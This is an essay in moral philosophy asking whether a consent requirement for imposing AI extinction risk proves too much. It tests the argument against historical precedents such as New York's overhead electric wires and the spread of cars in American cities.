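# Does requiring consent to AI extinction risk prove too much?

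## What the consent test says and why it seems to forbid everything

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being. Several critics also object on moral grounds that the companies building it are gambling with other people's lives without asking them. This objection appeals to a consent test, meaning any rule that permits someone to expose others to a chance of harm only if they agree, individually or as a group. Philosophers call exposing another person to such a chance "risk imposition."

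The usual objection to the consent test is that it proves too much. An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also establish something plainly false, which is a sign that the reasoning is flawed, even if nobody can yet say where. Electricity, cars, vaccines, fossil fuels and nuclear deterrence killed or endangered people who had never agreed to them, so the test would seem to forbid them all. A rule that would have left the world without electric light looks like a bad one, so on this view it cannot show that AI companies are doing wrong.

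### The taxi and the bridge

The complaint is common in writing against the AI industry. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, for instance, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of releasing their systems "without our permission or consent". The mathematician Olle Häggström gives a more careful version in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a passenger in the back of a taxi with two close family members. A drawbridge ahead has begun to rise, and the driver asks whether to try jumping it. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

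Häggström then considers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet out when Häggström wrote. He grants that this case differs from the taxi case in three ways. First, the passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. Second, the stakes are far larger in the AI case. The benefit is a useful product for many millions of customers rather than five minutes, and the risk is to eight billion lives rather than four. Third, the driver asks, whereas Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people whose lives are at stake. In Häggström's view, all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the taxi driver has.

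The driver in this example does two things wrong, though: he fails to ask the passengers, and he takes a 1 percent chance of killing them for the sake of five minutes. That risk would be reckless even if the passengers had agreed to it. To see what consent contributes, we need a case where the risk is reasonable but nobody has been asked, and the same taxi ride includes one. On its way to the canal, the taxi passes hundreds of pedestrians, each of whom has a tiny chance of being hit and killed. The driver asks none of them for consent, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong.

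### The objection step by step

Written out, the objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. It is wrong to impose a risk of death on people who have not consented to it.
2. The people who built and ran power grids, cars, vaccination programmes, coal plants and nuclear arsenals imposed risks of death on others who had not consented.
3. They did not act wrongly in doing so.
4. So the first premise is false.

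The argument is valid. The first two premises together imply that the people who built the grids acted wrongly, and the third denies this, so anyone who accepts the second and third has to reject the first. Because the first premise covers every case, a single counterexample refutes it. A critic who thinks nuclear deterrence or coal was wrong all along can drop those examples but still has to answer the example of electricity.

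If the objection works, it defeats one argument against the AI companies, but it does not show that they are acting permissibly. They might still be taking a bad bargain, like the driver at the bridge.

A similar objection appears in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, arguing that AI will eventually drive most economic growth. The author also denies that a threat to "the world" is new. The spread of farming brought war, slavery and population replacement that wiped out whole hunter-gatherer cultures, and their members lost everything that mattered to them. The author is happy to accept a similar trade now, and glad that earlier generations accepted theirs.

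This is a weak reply to the consent test. The people who now approve of the trade live thousands of years later and inherited its benefits. The hunter-gatherers who died or became slaves made no trade. If the comparison with farming holds, it better supports the view that some of the precedents were wrong than the view that consent does not matter.

### Nozick's question and the paralysis problem

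The difficulty long predates the AI debate. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) described a person's rights as a boundary that others may not ordinarily cross without permission. He asked how small a chance of crossing that boundary still counts as a violation. According to a research project at Stockholm University, he was the first to discuss the role of risk in moral rights. Killing someone violates their rights, and the question is whether imposing a one-in-a-million chance of killing them does too.

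One answer is to set a probability threshold that is lower for graver harms. On this view, an act violates someone's rights when the probability of a harm multiplied by its size reaches some fixed value. Nozick considered what that value could be in a natural-rights tradition where stealing even "a penny or a pin" is a violation. It could be no higher than a penny, and perhaps lower, since a pin may be worth less. If a death counts as a loss of ten million dollars, or a billion pennies, a figure chosen only for illustration, then a one-in-a-billion chance of death equals an expected loss of one penny and violates the victim's rights. Anyone who wants a higher value has to explain why a small certain loss violates rights when an equally large expected loss does not. Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way of doing this.

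In a footnote, he suggested that it might be a mistake to look for a cutoff probability at all. A theory could instead start from considerations "perpendicular" to probability, and so forbid one act while allowing another with greater expected harm. He added that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of this kind.

Nozick gave several reasons why asking people for consent beforehand can fail even when nobody would refuse. An agent may know that an act will hurt someone but have no way to find out whom. The victim may be known but out of reach. Or the only way to identify the victim may be a ruinously expensive survey of the whole population. For risky acts he then set out three possible policies: forbid the act, permit it if the agent compensates the people actually harmed, or permit it if the agent compensates everyone who ran the risk. Paying afterwards works well enough for damage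 like a broken fence, but a person who has been killed cannot collect. If nothing can make up for a death, he thought, the next best thing might be to pay everyone exposed to the risk, but he expected that working out and making all those payments would be enormously expensive. Compensation is therefore a poor substitute for consent to lethal risks, which are the risks at issue in the objection.

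The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes what would follow if A's right not to be killed by B also forbade B from doing anything that raises the probability of A's death by any amount. B could not drive a car in the town where A lives, and neither could anyone else. According to the entry, a right this strict "would make human society impossible".

Theories that ground morality in agreement seem better placed, since consent is already central to them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia shows that requiring actual agreement leads to the same problem. Any resident could veto every driver in town, and the residents would block one another in "a society of stalemates". In a town of 100,000 where 99.99 percent of people are willing to put up with cars, the ten who refuse would stop everyone from driving. Those ten would also need permission from the other 99,990 for every risk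 they impose themselves.

Even toasting a slice of bread carries some chance, in the order of one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, as Martin Smith points out in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. Surely the neighbour has no right against this. Yet a strict right not to face risks from others would forbid nearly every ordinary activity, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines two ways to escape it. A defender of the right can say that it covers only risks above some threshold, or can give up the idea that rights are absolute.

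Klaus Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that people also have a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others, because without it they would lose most of their freedom to act. If he is correct, the resident who vetoes every driver infringes the drivers' right. Giving everyone a veto would then protect one right by violating another, which helps explain why the resulting paralysis seems absurd as well as impractical.

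### Why a crowd cannot consent like a patient

Much of the consent test's appeal comes from medicine, where a doctor needs the patient's informed consent before operating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the requirement as giving a single person with no expertise "veto power" over the experts. This is workable because the doctor knows who the patient is, and a refusal stops only that patient's treatment. But nobody can list in advance everyone a dam might drown, and engineers cannot build it only for the people downstream who consent.

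The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson drew a dilemma from this in 2006, and Häggström takes it up in his discussion of AI. Suppose a large project needs the informed consent of everyone it affects. If that gives each person a veto, the requirement amounts to a ban on projects that affect many people. Häggström adds that this would halt technological progress and the wealth it brings. If it gives them anything less than a veto, some people will bear the risk after saying no. Hansson thinks this shouldn't be called informed consent, because the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

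Häggström, who gave the taxi example, accepts the dilemma. He concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit projects on the scale of a society. He asks for democratic approval by the population at large, not a veto for each of eight billion people. He thinks this would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who know the subject, and in 2025 he saw neither. He therefore rejects the objection's first premise, at least if "consent" there means the consent of each person, so the numbered argument does not refute his view.

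The taxi example gives him less support if consent can be collective. Suppose two of the three passengers vote to jump the bridge and the third refuses. Few people would think the vote settles the matter, and a decent driver would at least let the third passenger out first. The example is forceful because each passenger has a veto and could, in principle, leave the car. An election gives voters neither a veto nor a way out. Those who want collective consent therefore need another reason why a majority may commit a minority to a risk of death. One plausible reason, which the taxi example does little to support, is that some decisions have to go one way for everyone, so a fair vote is the closest anyone can come to asking each person.

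### Four things that people mean by consent

The consent test can be read as an individual veto, where one person's refusal blocks an activity, but it has other readings. Most of the dispute about precedents depends on which reading the parties have in mind.

Collective consent is approval on behalf of a whole population, such as through a vote, a legislature or a treaty. On this reading, the objection's second premise starts to look doubtful. Parliaments license drivers, set speed limits and could ban cars if enough voters wanted it, so one can fairly say that the public, including those who object, has agreed to traffic. Nozick came close to this view when he wrote that a society might decide that mining or running trains is valuable enough to allow despite the danger to passers-by. His difficulty was that people living without a government have no body entitled to make that decision, a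 problem that people with a government don't face.

The journalist Sigal Samuel (2024), in *Objection 1: "Our use is our consent"*, concedes that a few individuals decided by fiat to introduce many great inventions, from the printing press and the telegraph to electricity and the internet. Samuel points out that consulting the public was hard before mass communications. A rule requiring a vote beforehand would have ruled out the early years of many technologies, but most would pass if later approval counted. Neither rule would bring life to a stop, because a minority could no longer block everything.

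Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give if they were informed and reasonable, whether or not anyone asks them. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing the rules of their society before they know their own place in it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Rawls did not let them know their chances of landing in any position, and concluded that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi let them assume that their chance of occupying a position equals the share of the population in it. If a fifth of the people will be migrant workers, each chooser assumes a 20 percent chance of being one. He concluded that they would pick the society with the highest expected well-being.

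The difference matters when the method is applied to technology. Choosers who weigh probabilities can accept a small chance of dying in traffic for the benefits of traffic, but choosers who look only at the worst thing that could happen to anyone might refuse, which would bring back something like paralysis. This is no objection to Rawls, who was choosing among whole social orders, but it shows that hypothetical consent permits ordinary technology only if the imagined people are willing to take some risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that the exercise helps with real risks, since not knowing one's place in society is quite unlike not knowing whether a boiler will burst. Another worry is that hypothetical consent doesn't require asking anyone, so an AI company could claim it as easily as an electricity company could.

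The last kind is consent inferred from use. Samuel reports the argument that people agree to what AI companies are doing by using their products. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million active users two months after its launch. Samuel gives three replies. First, consent must be informed, and much of the public knows little about the downsides of these systems. Second, people use some technologies because they fear falling behind without them. Samuel, for example, uses the social network X only because the job seems to require it. Third, someone who uses a chatbot to write a grocery list has not agreed to the building of a machine that generally surpasses human abilities. The third reply seems the best because it applies even to a well-informed and willing user.

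In the precedents, use mostly fails to answer the objection, which concerns people exposed to a technology's risks without using it. A motorist may accept the dangers of the road by driving on it, but other people's driving doesn't show that a pedestrian who owns no car has agreed to them. If the test requires everyone exposed to be a user, a single non-user can again veto the activity, but if it requires only that many people be users, it hardly protects bystanders.

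The objection as stated defeats the individual-veto reading but leaves the other readings largely unaffected. A looser test avoids absurd conclusions about toasters by permitting more, but the more it permits, the harder it is to show that AI companies fail it.

### Two ways to answer, and a right with exemptions

There are two replies to any claim that an argument proves too much. One is to find a relevant difference between the case at hand and the supposed precedents, and to narrow the principle so that it no longer covers the precedents. Samuel does this by saying that the printing press and electricity brought real harms but never threatened to wipe out humanity. The difference has to matter for a reason that someone could accept before hearing about AI. Nobody would base a moral principle on the fact that electricity runs through wires while AI runs on chips, for example. Extinction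 is a far more serious candidate, but it also needs an argument, and the forum post about farming denies that it marks a moral boundary.

The other reply is to deny the third premise and accept that some of the precedents were wrong. It is easy to accept that burning coal beside a poor neighbourhood wronged the people who lived there, but hardly anyone can believe that making toast wrongs the neighbours. Each precedent also consists of many separate acts, so a person can approve of electric power as a whole and still condemn a company that strung its wires carelessly. A defender of consent need not give the same reply to every precedent.

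Hansson's own proposal allows for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as a prima facie right not to face risks from other people's actions, meaning a right that holds by default but can be overridden for good enough reasons. It has to be overridden often, or social life would be impossible, so we need to know when imposing a risk without consent is justified. The entry calls this an "exemption problem". Part of Hansson's answer is that people may exchange risks and benefits on fair terms.

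The proposal adds "unless an exemption applies" to the end of the first premise, so precedents such as the history of electricity no longer refute the premise and instead become evidence about where the exemptions lie. Someone who only adds up harms and benefits has no reason to treat the missing consent as a problem in itself. Under Hansson's rule, anyone who imposes a risk must justify it to the people exposed, and failing to do so counts against the imposer.

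Philosophers disagree about whether a justified risk still infringes a right. David McCarthy, whose position Smith examines, thinks that every risk imposition, however small, infringes a right, but that doing so is often permissible. His example is a person who suddenly falls ill and takes a life-saving drug from someone else's stockpile because there is no time to ask. This infringes the owner's right but is justified. Smith objects that wanting toast is a trivial reason compared with saving a life, and that if it is enough to justify infringing the neighbour's right, that right can hardly matter much. Steigleder builds the exception into the right itself, which in his version protects people only from risks that others impose "without sufficient reasons". The neighbour then has no complaint about the toast. This seems the better account of the toast case, though it makes the theory depend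 entirely on what counts as "sufficient".

Each historical case suggests a way to fill in that word. Electric power suggests an exemption for risks that are very small for each bystander, cars suggest one for risks that people impose on one another, and vaccines suggest one for risks that come with a larger protection for the same person. Fossil fuels are harder to exempt, because many of the people they kill gain little from their use, so the defence has to appeal to benefits for others. Defenders of nuclear deterrence say that the threat prevents something worse. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb, and later those who built particle colliders, relied on the claim that the chance of ending the world was negligible. To save the complaint against the AI companies, an exemption must cover the technologies worth keeping but not frontier AI.

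## Electricity: small risks to bystanders

Electric power looks like the easiest precedent to excuse. The chance that somebody else's electricity will kill a given person is tiny, and perhaps risks that small need nobody's consent. New York in the late 1880s is a good test of this idea, because the lighting companies' overhead wires exposed everyone who walked down the street to a small risk, and the city eventually refused to tolerate it.

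### The wires over New York

In 1880 the Brush Electric Company lit Madison Square Park and part of Broadway with arc lamps, which send a powerful current through carbon rods. According to the NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*, one arc lamp did the work of four or five gas lamps, and shopkeepers liked having their windows visible all night. The circuits ran at 2,000 volts or more. The companies strung them on poles beside telegraph, telephone and alarm lines, and the insulation rotted in the weather. If a lighting wire sagged onto a telegraph wire, the telegraph wire could become deadly several streets away.

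In April 1888 a wire dangling over East Broadway killed a 15-year-old pedlar named Streiffer when he took hold of it. He was a Romanian immigrant who helped support his mother and eight siblings. As Mandelstam recounts in *Invisible but Essential*, the *New-York Daily Tribune* called it almost a pity that the wire hadn't killed a millionaire, since that might have startled the city into burying the wires.

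Figures for the deaths are poor. In *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison, October 22nd, 1889*, the engineer Harold Brown counted 10 deaths from electric lighting in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888, and guessed that he had found little more than half of them. He was campaigning against alternating current with help from Thomas Edison's company, whose rivals sold it, so the guess deserves some suspicion. He enclosed a more useful list of eighteen deaths around the country, with names and often occupations. Most of the dead worked for lighting, telegraph or telephone companies, but they also included two clerks, two fruit dealers and a child. George Westinghouse, who sold alternating current, replied to such attacks that streetcars and gas lighting had killed 87 people in a year and accidental electrocution only five.

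On 11 October 1889, John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union, climbed a pole near New York's City Hall to work on wires that should have carried only a low voltage. One of them had touched a high-voltage line some blocks away, and the current killed him. His body hung burning above the lunchtime crowd. Three days later, according to *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004), Mayor Hugh Grant had the high-voltage arc lights shut off, and much of Manhattan went dark. According to h2g2's *The Accidental Electrocution of John Feeks* (2023), a community-written guide and not a strong source, some people were afraid to touch electric doorbells, and building owners cut the wires that crossed their roofs.

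New York State had been trying to get the wires underground since 1884. Its first law set a deadline of November 1885, which was impossible to meet. Later laws created a board to oversee the building of underground conduits, but by 1889 the conduits still didn't have enough room for the main arc-lighting companies. After Feeks died, the mayor ordered city workers to take down badly insulated wires, and the companies won an injunction to stop them. A higher court threw out the injunction in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*. The presiding judge, Van Brunt, wrote that "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure". Under the ruling, the city could cut down a dangerous wire without first giving its owner a chance to repair it.

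The Department of Public Works' *Report for the Quarter and Year ending December 31, 1889* records that in three months the city took down 1,061 poles and about 709 miles of wire. The city also relit 6,381 old gas lamps to replace 1,190 electric ones, which left only 145 electric lights in its streets and other public places. Burying the rest of the network took much longer, and many lines stayed overhead for decades.

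### Who had agreed to the danger

Households and shops that installed wiring chose to live with electricity, but in New York many of them faced less danger than the people outside. Edison's company had supplied buildings in lower Manhattan through underground cables since 1882. Edison wrote in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889) that the voltage in this system was no higher than 220 and was harmless. He was advertising his own product, but the deaths that alarmed the city did come from the high-voltage lines overhead. Streiffer was not a customer of the company whose current killed him.

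Linemen are a harder case because they took dangerous work for pay. But Feeks had taken a job on telegraph wires and had no way of knowing that one of them carried a lighting company's current, so accepting the risk of a fall did not mean he accepted the risk from that current.

The companies could still say that the public had agreed on everyone's behalf. They held charters under state law, and the city's common council had passed a resolution allowing their poles and wires. This was ordinary collective consent, but the judges didn't think it was enough. Van Brunt doubted that even the legislature could authorise a business that unavoidably endangered people in a public street, unless it closed the street and provided compensation. Barrett, concurring, pointed out that the companies had incorporated under a law of 1848, when probably nobody had imagined lighting streets this way. In his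 view, the legislature had never authorised uninsulated wires. This limit seems sensible, because a council that votes for street lighting agrees to some risk, but not to any risk the contractor later takes to save money.

### Toast and the trouble with a cutoff

Someone who wants to exempt small risks can reply that the New York wires were too dangerous, while a modern power supply is safe enough. They then have to draw a line between the two, most obviously at some probability of harm.

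Suppose each slice of toast a person makes adds a one-in-a-billion risk to their neighbour. For the sake of argument, Smith sets a cutoff of one in 500,000, below which a risk infringes nobody's rights. A single slice falls well below it, but a person who makes a slice every day reaches the cutoff in about five and a half years. Making toast after that surely doesn't infringe the neighbour's rights, so the cutoff should apply to each slice separately. But a lighting company could then defend its network in the same way, by applying the cutoff to each wire separately.

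The cutoff is hard to defend when applied to the wires. New York had about 1.5 million people in 1890. If the wires killed three passers-by a year (an invented but not absurd figure), each resident's yearly chance of dying this way was one in 500,000, exactly at the limit. A fourth death would take the companies from infringing nobody's rights to infringing those of all 1.5 million residents. Dividing the same wires among several companies would also bring each company under the limit without making the street any safer.

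It is hard to justify one cutoff over another. Sune Holm concluded that the paralysis problem looks fatal to a right against risk unless someone can adequately explain where the cutoff falls. Like Nozick, he noted that stealing even a pin violates a right, so a defender of the cutoff has to explain why the right against risk should apply only above a minimum level of risk.

Small risks also add up across people. Smith takes an example from David McCarthy in which a man must get rid of a toxic chemical. He can dump it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure to a harmful dose, or in a river with a million people downstream, who each then have a one-in-a-million chance. If the cutoff lies between those two figures, dumping the chemical in the pond infringes the neighbour's right, but dumping it in the river infringes nobody's. The cutoff therefore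 favours the river, even though the chance of harming at least one person there is about 63 percent if the risks are independent. Applying the cutoff to the total chance that anyone gets hurt would fix this, but then the combined risk from a city's toasters would probably exceed it.

A cutoff also permits things that nobody should do. Suppose a man puts one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The stranger's chance of dying is one in 600,000, which is below the cutoff, but a bystander could still rightly use force to stop the man.

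Several philosophers have tried to explain the moral difference between the gunman and the man with the toaster. Nozick thought it mattered whether the activity was valuable to society or an ordinary part of people's lives. Smith answers that making toast would be no more wrong if hardly anyone owned a toaster. McCarthy points to intention, since the gunman means to impose a risk and the man making toast doesn't. Holm similarly points to the person's reasons for acting. Smith objects to both with the case of a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers to make him toast if he will play the revolver game on his neighbour. He only wants breakfast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but that hardly makes the act any better.

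### When a death needs explaining

Smith proposes that the word "risk" covers two different things, how probable a harm is and how abnormal it would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need if it happened. If the revolver kills the stranger, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers, just as some set of numbers has to win a lottery. If making toast kills the neighbour, people will want to know about the wiring, what stood near the toaster and why nobody raised the alarm.

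Smith makes this more exact by ranking the ways things could go from most to least normal, starting at zero. The abnormality of a harm is the gap in rank between the most normal cases in which a person does the act and the most normal cases in which the act harms someone. The gap is zero for the revolver game, however many revolvers there are, and large for making toast. On this account, people have a right that others not act in ways that make harm to them too normal, however improbable the harm is.

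Spreading a danger over many people doesn't make it pass this test. If it would be normal for the chemical to poison somebody downstream, it would be normal for it to poison some particular person. So if everyone is equally exposed, the right protects each of them.

On this account, New York's old wires were wrong but electric power is permissible, which is the result most people would want. By October 1889 the insulation was failing all over the network. Van Brunt wrote that any passer-by might be "struck dead in the street" without having done anything careless, and Edison expected more deaths as the insulation aged. Such deaths were a normal result of running those wires, so the companies were infringing people's rights even if each person's chance of dying was very small. Shocks and electrical fires still kill people, but when someone dies from a sound, well-maintained supply, investigators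 usually look for a fault.

Smith's view is harder to accept when harm is abnormal for each person but likely overall. Smith considers a version of the river case with a high fence and penalties for trespassing. Anyone poisoned would have had to climb the fence, which would call for an explanation, so dumping the chemical might infringe nobody's rights. But if enough people live downstream, the chance that somebody is hurt could still be 63 percent. A national power grid is rather like the fenced river. Its engineers can predict that it will kill some bystanders over the years, though each death will have its own unusual explanation. Smith accepts that people who think dumping in the river is always the worse choice will need a reason besides this right, and the expected number of deaths is the obvious candidate.

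Smith's account also needs its own threshold for how abnormal a harm must be before the right no longer covers it. With a very high threshold, the right would cover the fenced river, but it would also cover more and more of ordinary life and bring back the paralysis. How normal a death seems also depends on how we describe the act. A death from "lighting a street" sounds like a freak accident, while one from "running 2,000 volts through rotten insulation" sounds like a matter of time. Smith grants that difficult cases will need a more principled way of choosing the description. The problem is worse with a new technology, because nobody has yet seen enough of it to know what normally happens.

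### Learning from deaths in the street

New Yorkers in 1880 could not have settled these questions before the first arc lamp went up, and they didn't have to. Each fatal accident killed one person in one street, and people could usually find out roughly what had gone wrong. Feeks died in front of a crowd, a short walk from the offices of the people who could address the danger. The gas lamps were still there, so the city could turn off most of its electric street lighting and go back to gas while it dealt with the wires.

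The learning was slow and unfair. Streiffer died four years after the legislature first ordered the wires underground, and another eighteen months passed before the city began removing the lines in earnest. The experts were also wrong about some things. Edison wanted the city to limit voltages, much as it already limited the pressure in steam boilers, and would have preferred to ban alternating current altogether. He also warned that burying the high-voltage wires would only move the deaths into manholes, shops and houses. But alternating current became the standard, and engineers made it much safer.

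So the city didn't need to know in advance which wires were dangerous or which remedy would work. It could try something, see who got hurt and change the rules. Streiffer and Feeks had not agreed to take part in that experiment, and the later improvements didn't help them. The method was tolerable for everyone else because each mistake killed few people, whereas an accident that killed everybody would leave no one to change the rules.

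## Automobiles: risks that people impose on one another

Cars cannot be excused on the ground that the danger to bystanders is tiny. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), the official count by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, reports 39,254 traffic deaths in 2024, including 7,080 pedestrians and 1,103 cyclists. In a country of about 340 million people, each resident's yearly chance of being killed in a crash while walking or cycling is therefore roughly one in 40,000, about twelve times the cutoff that Smith tried out on the toaster.

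The World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) puts worldwide road deaths at 1.16 million in 2025. More than half of those killed were not in a car, but that share includes motorcyclists, who account for nearly a third of all road deaths and mostly chose to ride. Down To Earth's *Road traffic deaths declined overall but those of cyclists and pedestrians rose* gives WHO figures for 2021 of 274,000 pedestrians and 71,000 cyclists killed, together nearly three in ten road deaths.

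The usual defence of driving is that people on the roads endanger one another and all benefit, so nobody has a special complaint. That defence would have puzzled many Americans a century ago, because most people in the street were not driving.

### The fight over the street

In 1920 most city people saw the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. *Street Rivals* (Norton 2007) describes children playing there and pedestrians crossing wherever they liked. A car was worth buying because it could go faster than a horse, but that speed endangered everyone else. Probably more than 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents between 1920 and 1929, and about three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians.

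The law mostly favored pedestrians. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes a New York traffic judge who explained in 1923 that "nobody has any inherent right to run an automobile at all". Driving was a privilege that the state could restrict or take away. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule that made pedestrians use crosswalks or cross at right angles.

Cincinnati tried a compromise in 1917: cars were limited to 8 miles an hour in the business district and 15 in residential areas, and pedestrians had to keep to sidewalks and crosswalks. According to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, one of the first people police arrested was Ella Bright, a schoolteacher who had crossed the wrong way after getting off a streetcar. Motorists generally ignored the speed limits, and deaths kept rising.

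In June 1922 a citizens' committee proposed requiring every car in the city to carry a governor, a mechanical device that would stop it from going faster than 25 miles an hour. A lawyer named Eli Frankenstein chaired the committee, whose members included two railroad men, the president of a rubber company and a letter carrier. Its entire budget of $1,392.66 came from Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer of barrel stoppers. In 1915 Pentlarge had hit a four-year-old boy with his car. The boy was slightly injured and was officially blamed for the accident.

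Historian Peter Norton says in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch* that the petitions for the governor carried 40,000 signatures, though he cannot vouch for all of them. Opponents had 2,200 donors, including some large corporations, and more than five times as much money. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all opposed the plan. Realtors predicted that property values would collapse, and opponents warned in full-page advertisements that the ordinance would build "a wall around the city" by keeping out every visitor without a governor. The committee ran smaller advertisements that read, "Your vote may mean your life." Opponents also pointed out that a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill at any speed.

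In November 1923, Cincinnati voters rejected the speed governor by 92,427 to 14,012. The city recorded 103 car deaths that year, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934.

The proposal failed, but it frightened the car industry. Norton describes how manufacturers, dealers and motor clubs, who called themselves "motordom", began to argue that recklessness caused accidents and that pedestrians could be reckless too. They popularised "jaywalker", an insult based on a slang word for a country bumpkin. In Los Angeles, E. B. Lefferts of the local automobile club helped get a law against jaywalking passed in 1924, then asked police to embarrass offenders in front of onlookers instead of arresting them. By 1930 most people accepted, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars.

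### What Cincinnati's voters decided

The vote is a rare case of the public being asked about a dangerous technology, and the result was clear, but the question was narrow. The ballot covered one device at one speed in one city, and cars had already been on the streets for about twenty years. Nobody in Cincinnati voted on whether to allow cars, or on whether children should give up playing in the road.

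Norton says that the car's takeover of the street was not "the choice of a democratic majority". This is true in that no majority ever voted for the whole change. It is harder to argue that a minority of motorists forced cars on an unwilling public, because Cincinnati's voters had seen the deaths and still rejected the remedy by more than six to one. The opponents' money surely helped, but advertising probably doesn't explain all of so large a margin. The 40,000 signatures don't prove much either way, since some may have been false and some people may have signed because they wanted a vote and then changed their minds.

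The result also does not show that Americans opposed speed governors in general. In a 1926 survey of police chiefs that Norton cites, 318 favoured them and 161 did not, and the chiefs' suggested limits averaged about 35 miles an hour. The warning about a wall around the city was an objection to Cincinnati acting alone, so a voter could have believed it and still welcomed a national rule.

So Cincinnati gave at most a limited collective consent, about two decades late. That consent also left out many of the people most at risk. According to 99% Invisible, half of the pedestrians who died in American cities at the time were under 16, and none of them could vote. The 14,012 people who voted for the governor, like the outvoted passenger at the drawbridge, had no way to escape the risk.

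### A gift from an evil deity

The title of the 99% Invisible episode comes from a 1923 cartoon in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*. In the cartoon, a driver kneels before the grille of a car and offers it a bowl of dead children, as the Ammonites supposedly sacrificed their children to the god Moloch in return for prosperity. Decades later, the law professor Guido Calabresi asked his students about much the same scenario.

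Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints a passage from Calabresi's 1985 book about a hypothetical he posed to students. He asked them to imagine that they were president, or controlled the legal system, and that an evil deity offered them a gift that would make life more pleasant. The gift could be anything they wanted, however idealistic or greedy, except that it could not save lives. In exchange, the deity would pick a thousand young men and women at random every year to die horribly. Almost all the students refused and were shocked at the question. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the automobile, which at the time killed about 55,000 Americans a year.

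Students who reject the gift but accept the car, which killed 55 times as many people, could defend their position by pointing to two differences. The deity kills its victims deliberately, in exchange for the gift, whereas a driver would get to work just as well if nobody died. The number of people the deity kills is also fixed, but people who accept cars can keep trying to make them safer. American road deaths per 100 million miles fell from 3.35 in 1975 to 1.19 in 2024, according to NHTSA.

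Calabresi answered the point about deliberate killing by saying that planners often know roughly how many people a project will kill. *Pricelessness and Life* (Keating 2005) quotes his example of the tunnel under Mont Blanc. It shortened the journey from Rome to Paris, and its builders could expect about one man to die for every kilometre they dug. Calabresi concluded that societies give up lives for convenience as well as for great causes. Still, the students' refusal shows how reluctant people are to approve of such an exchange when it is stated openly.

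One of Calabresi's former students objects to how the question is framed. In *Covid-19, the Evil Genius, and How to Think about Societal Risks*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, the former student remembers the figure as 50,000 deaths and complains that the puzzle puts the student in the position of a central planner. In a country of 300 million, 50,000 deaths a year gives the average person a one-in-6,000 chance of dying each year. Most people might accept that chance for the pleasure and convenience of driving, especially since they can lower it by staying sober and avoiding icy roads.

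This is a fair point, and it changes who consents. Calabresi's students had to choose on behalf of a thousand other people. Some may have refused because they thought no president has the authority to accept such an offer, even if they would take a similar risk themselves. But the blog's version doesn't remove the problem, because a pedestrian can't make other drivers sober, and some people would refuse the risk even if most would take it. By the same arithmetic, the deity's thousand deaths come to a risk of one in 300,000, much lower than the risk from cars, yet many people would still not want to accept the deity's offer.

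Keating agrees with Calabresi that a society has to trade lives against other goods, but he denies that it should do so as a market would, where a small convenience can outweigh a death if enough people enjoy it. He thinks it is fair to put someone in significant danger only for something of comparable value. He finds this idea in parts of American safety law that require a business to reduce a risk as far as is "feasible", meaning until any further reduction would threaten the long-run survival of the activity.

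This reasoning lets us judge the benefits of cars separately instead of accepting or refusing the gift as a whole. Being able to reach a hospital or a job may well be worth some danger to life, but arriving five minutes earlier is not. Someone who reasons this way can approve of driving and still think that Cincinnati should have voted for the speed governor. That assumes cars would have survived at 25 miles an hour, and motordom evidently feared they might not.

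### Trading one risk for another

So far the defence of driving depends on what people gain from it. A separate argument is that people endanger one another, and its classic statement comes from the law of accidents. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that accident victims have a right to payment from the person who caused the accident when the harm results from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" than the risks the victims impose in return.

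Two pilots flying in the same area expose each other to about the same risk of collision. If they collide and neither has been careless, neither owes the other anything. But a family in a house under the flight path poses no danger to aeroplanes, so the owner of a plane that crashes into the house must pay. Fletcher explained a famous English case in the same way. A landowner's new reservoir burst into an old shaft and flooded the neighbouring coal mine, and the courts made him pay although he was allowed to build it. Fletcher thought the result would have been different if the landowner had built it in textile country, among other people's dams and reservoirs.

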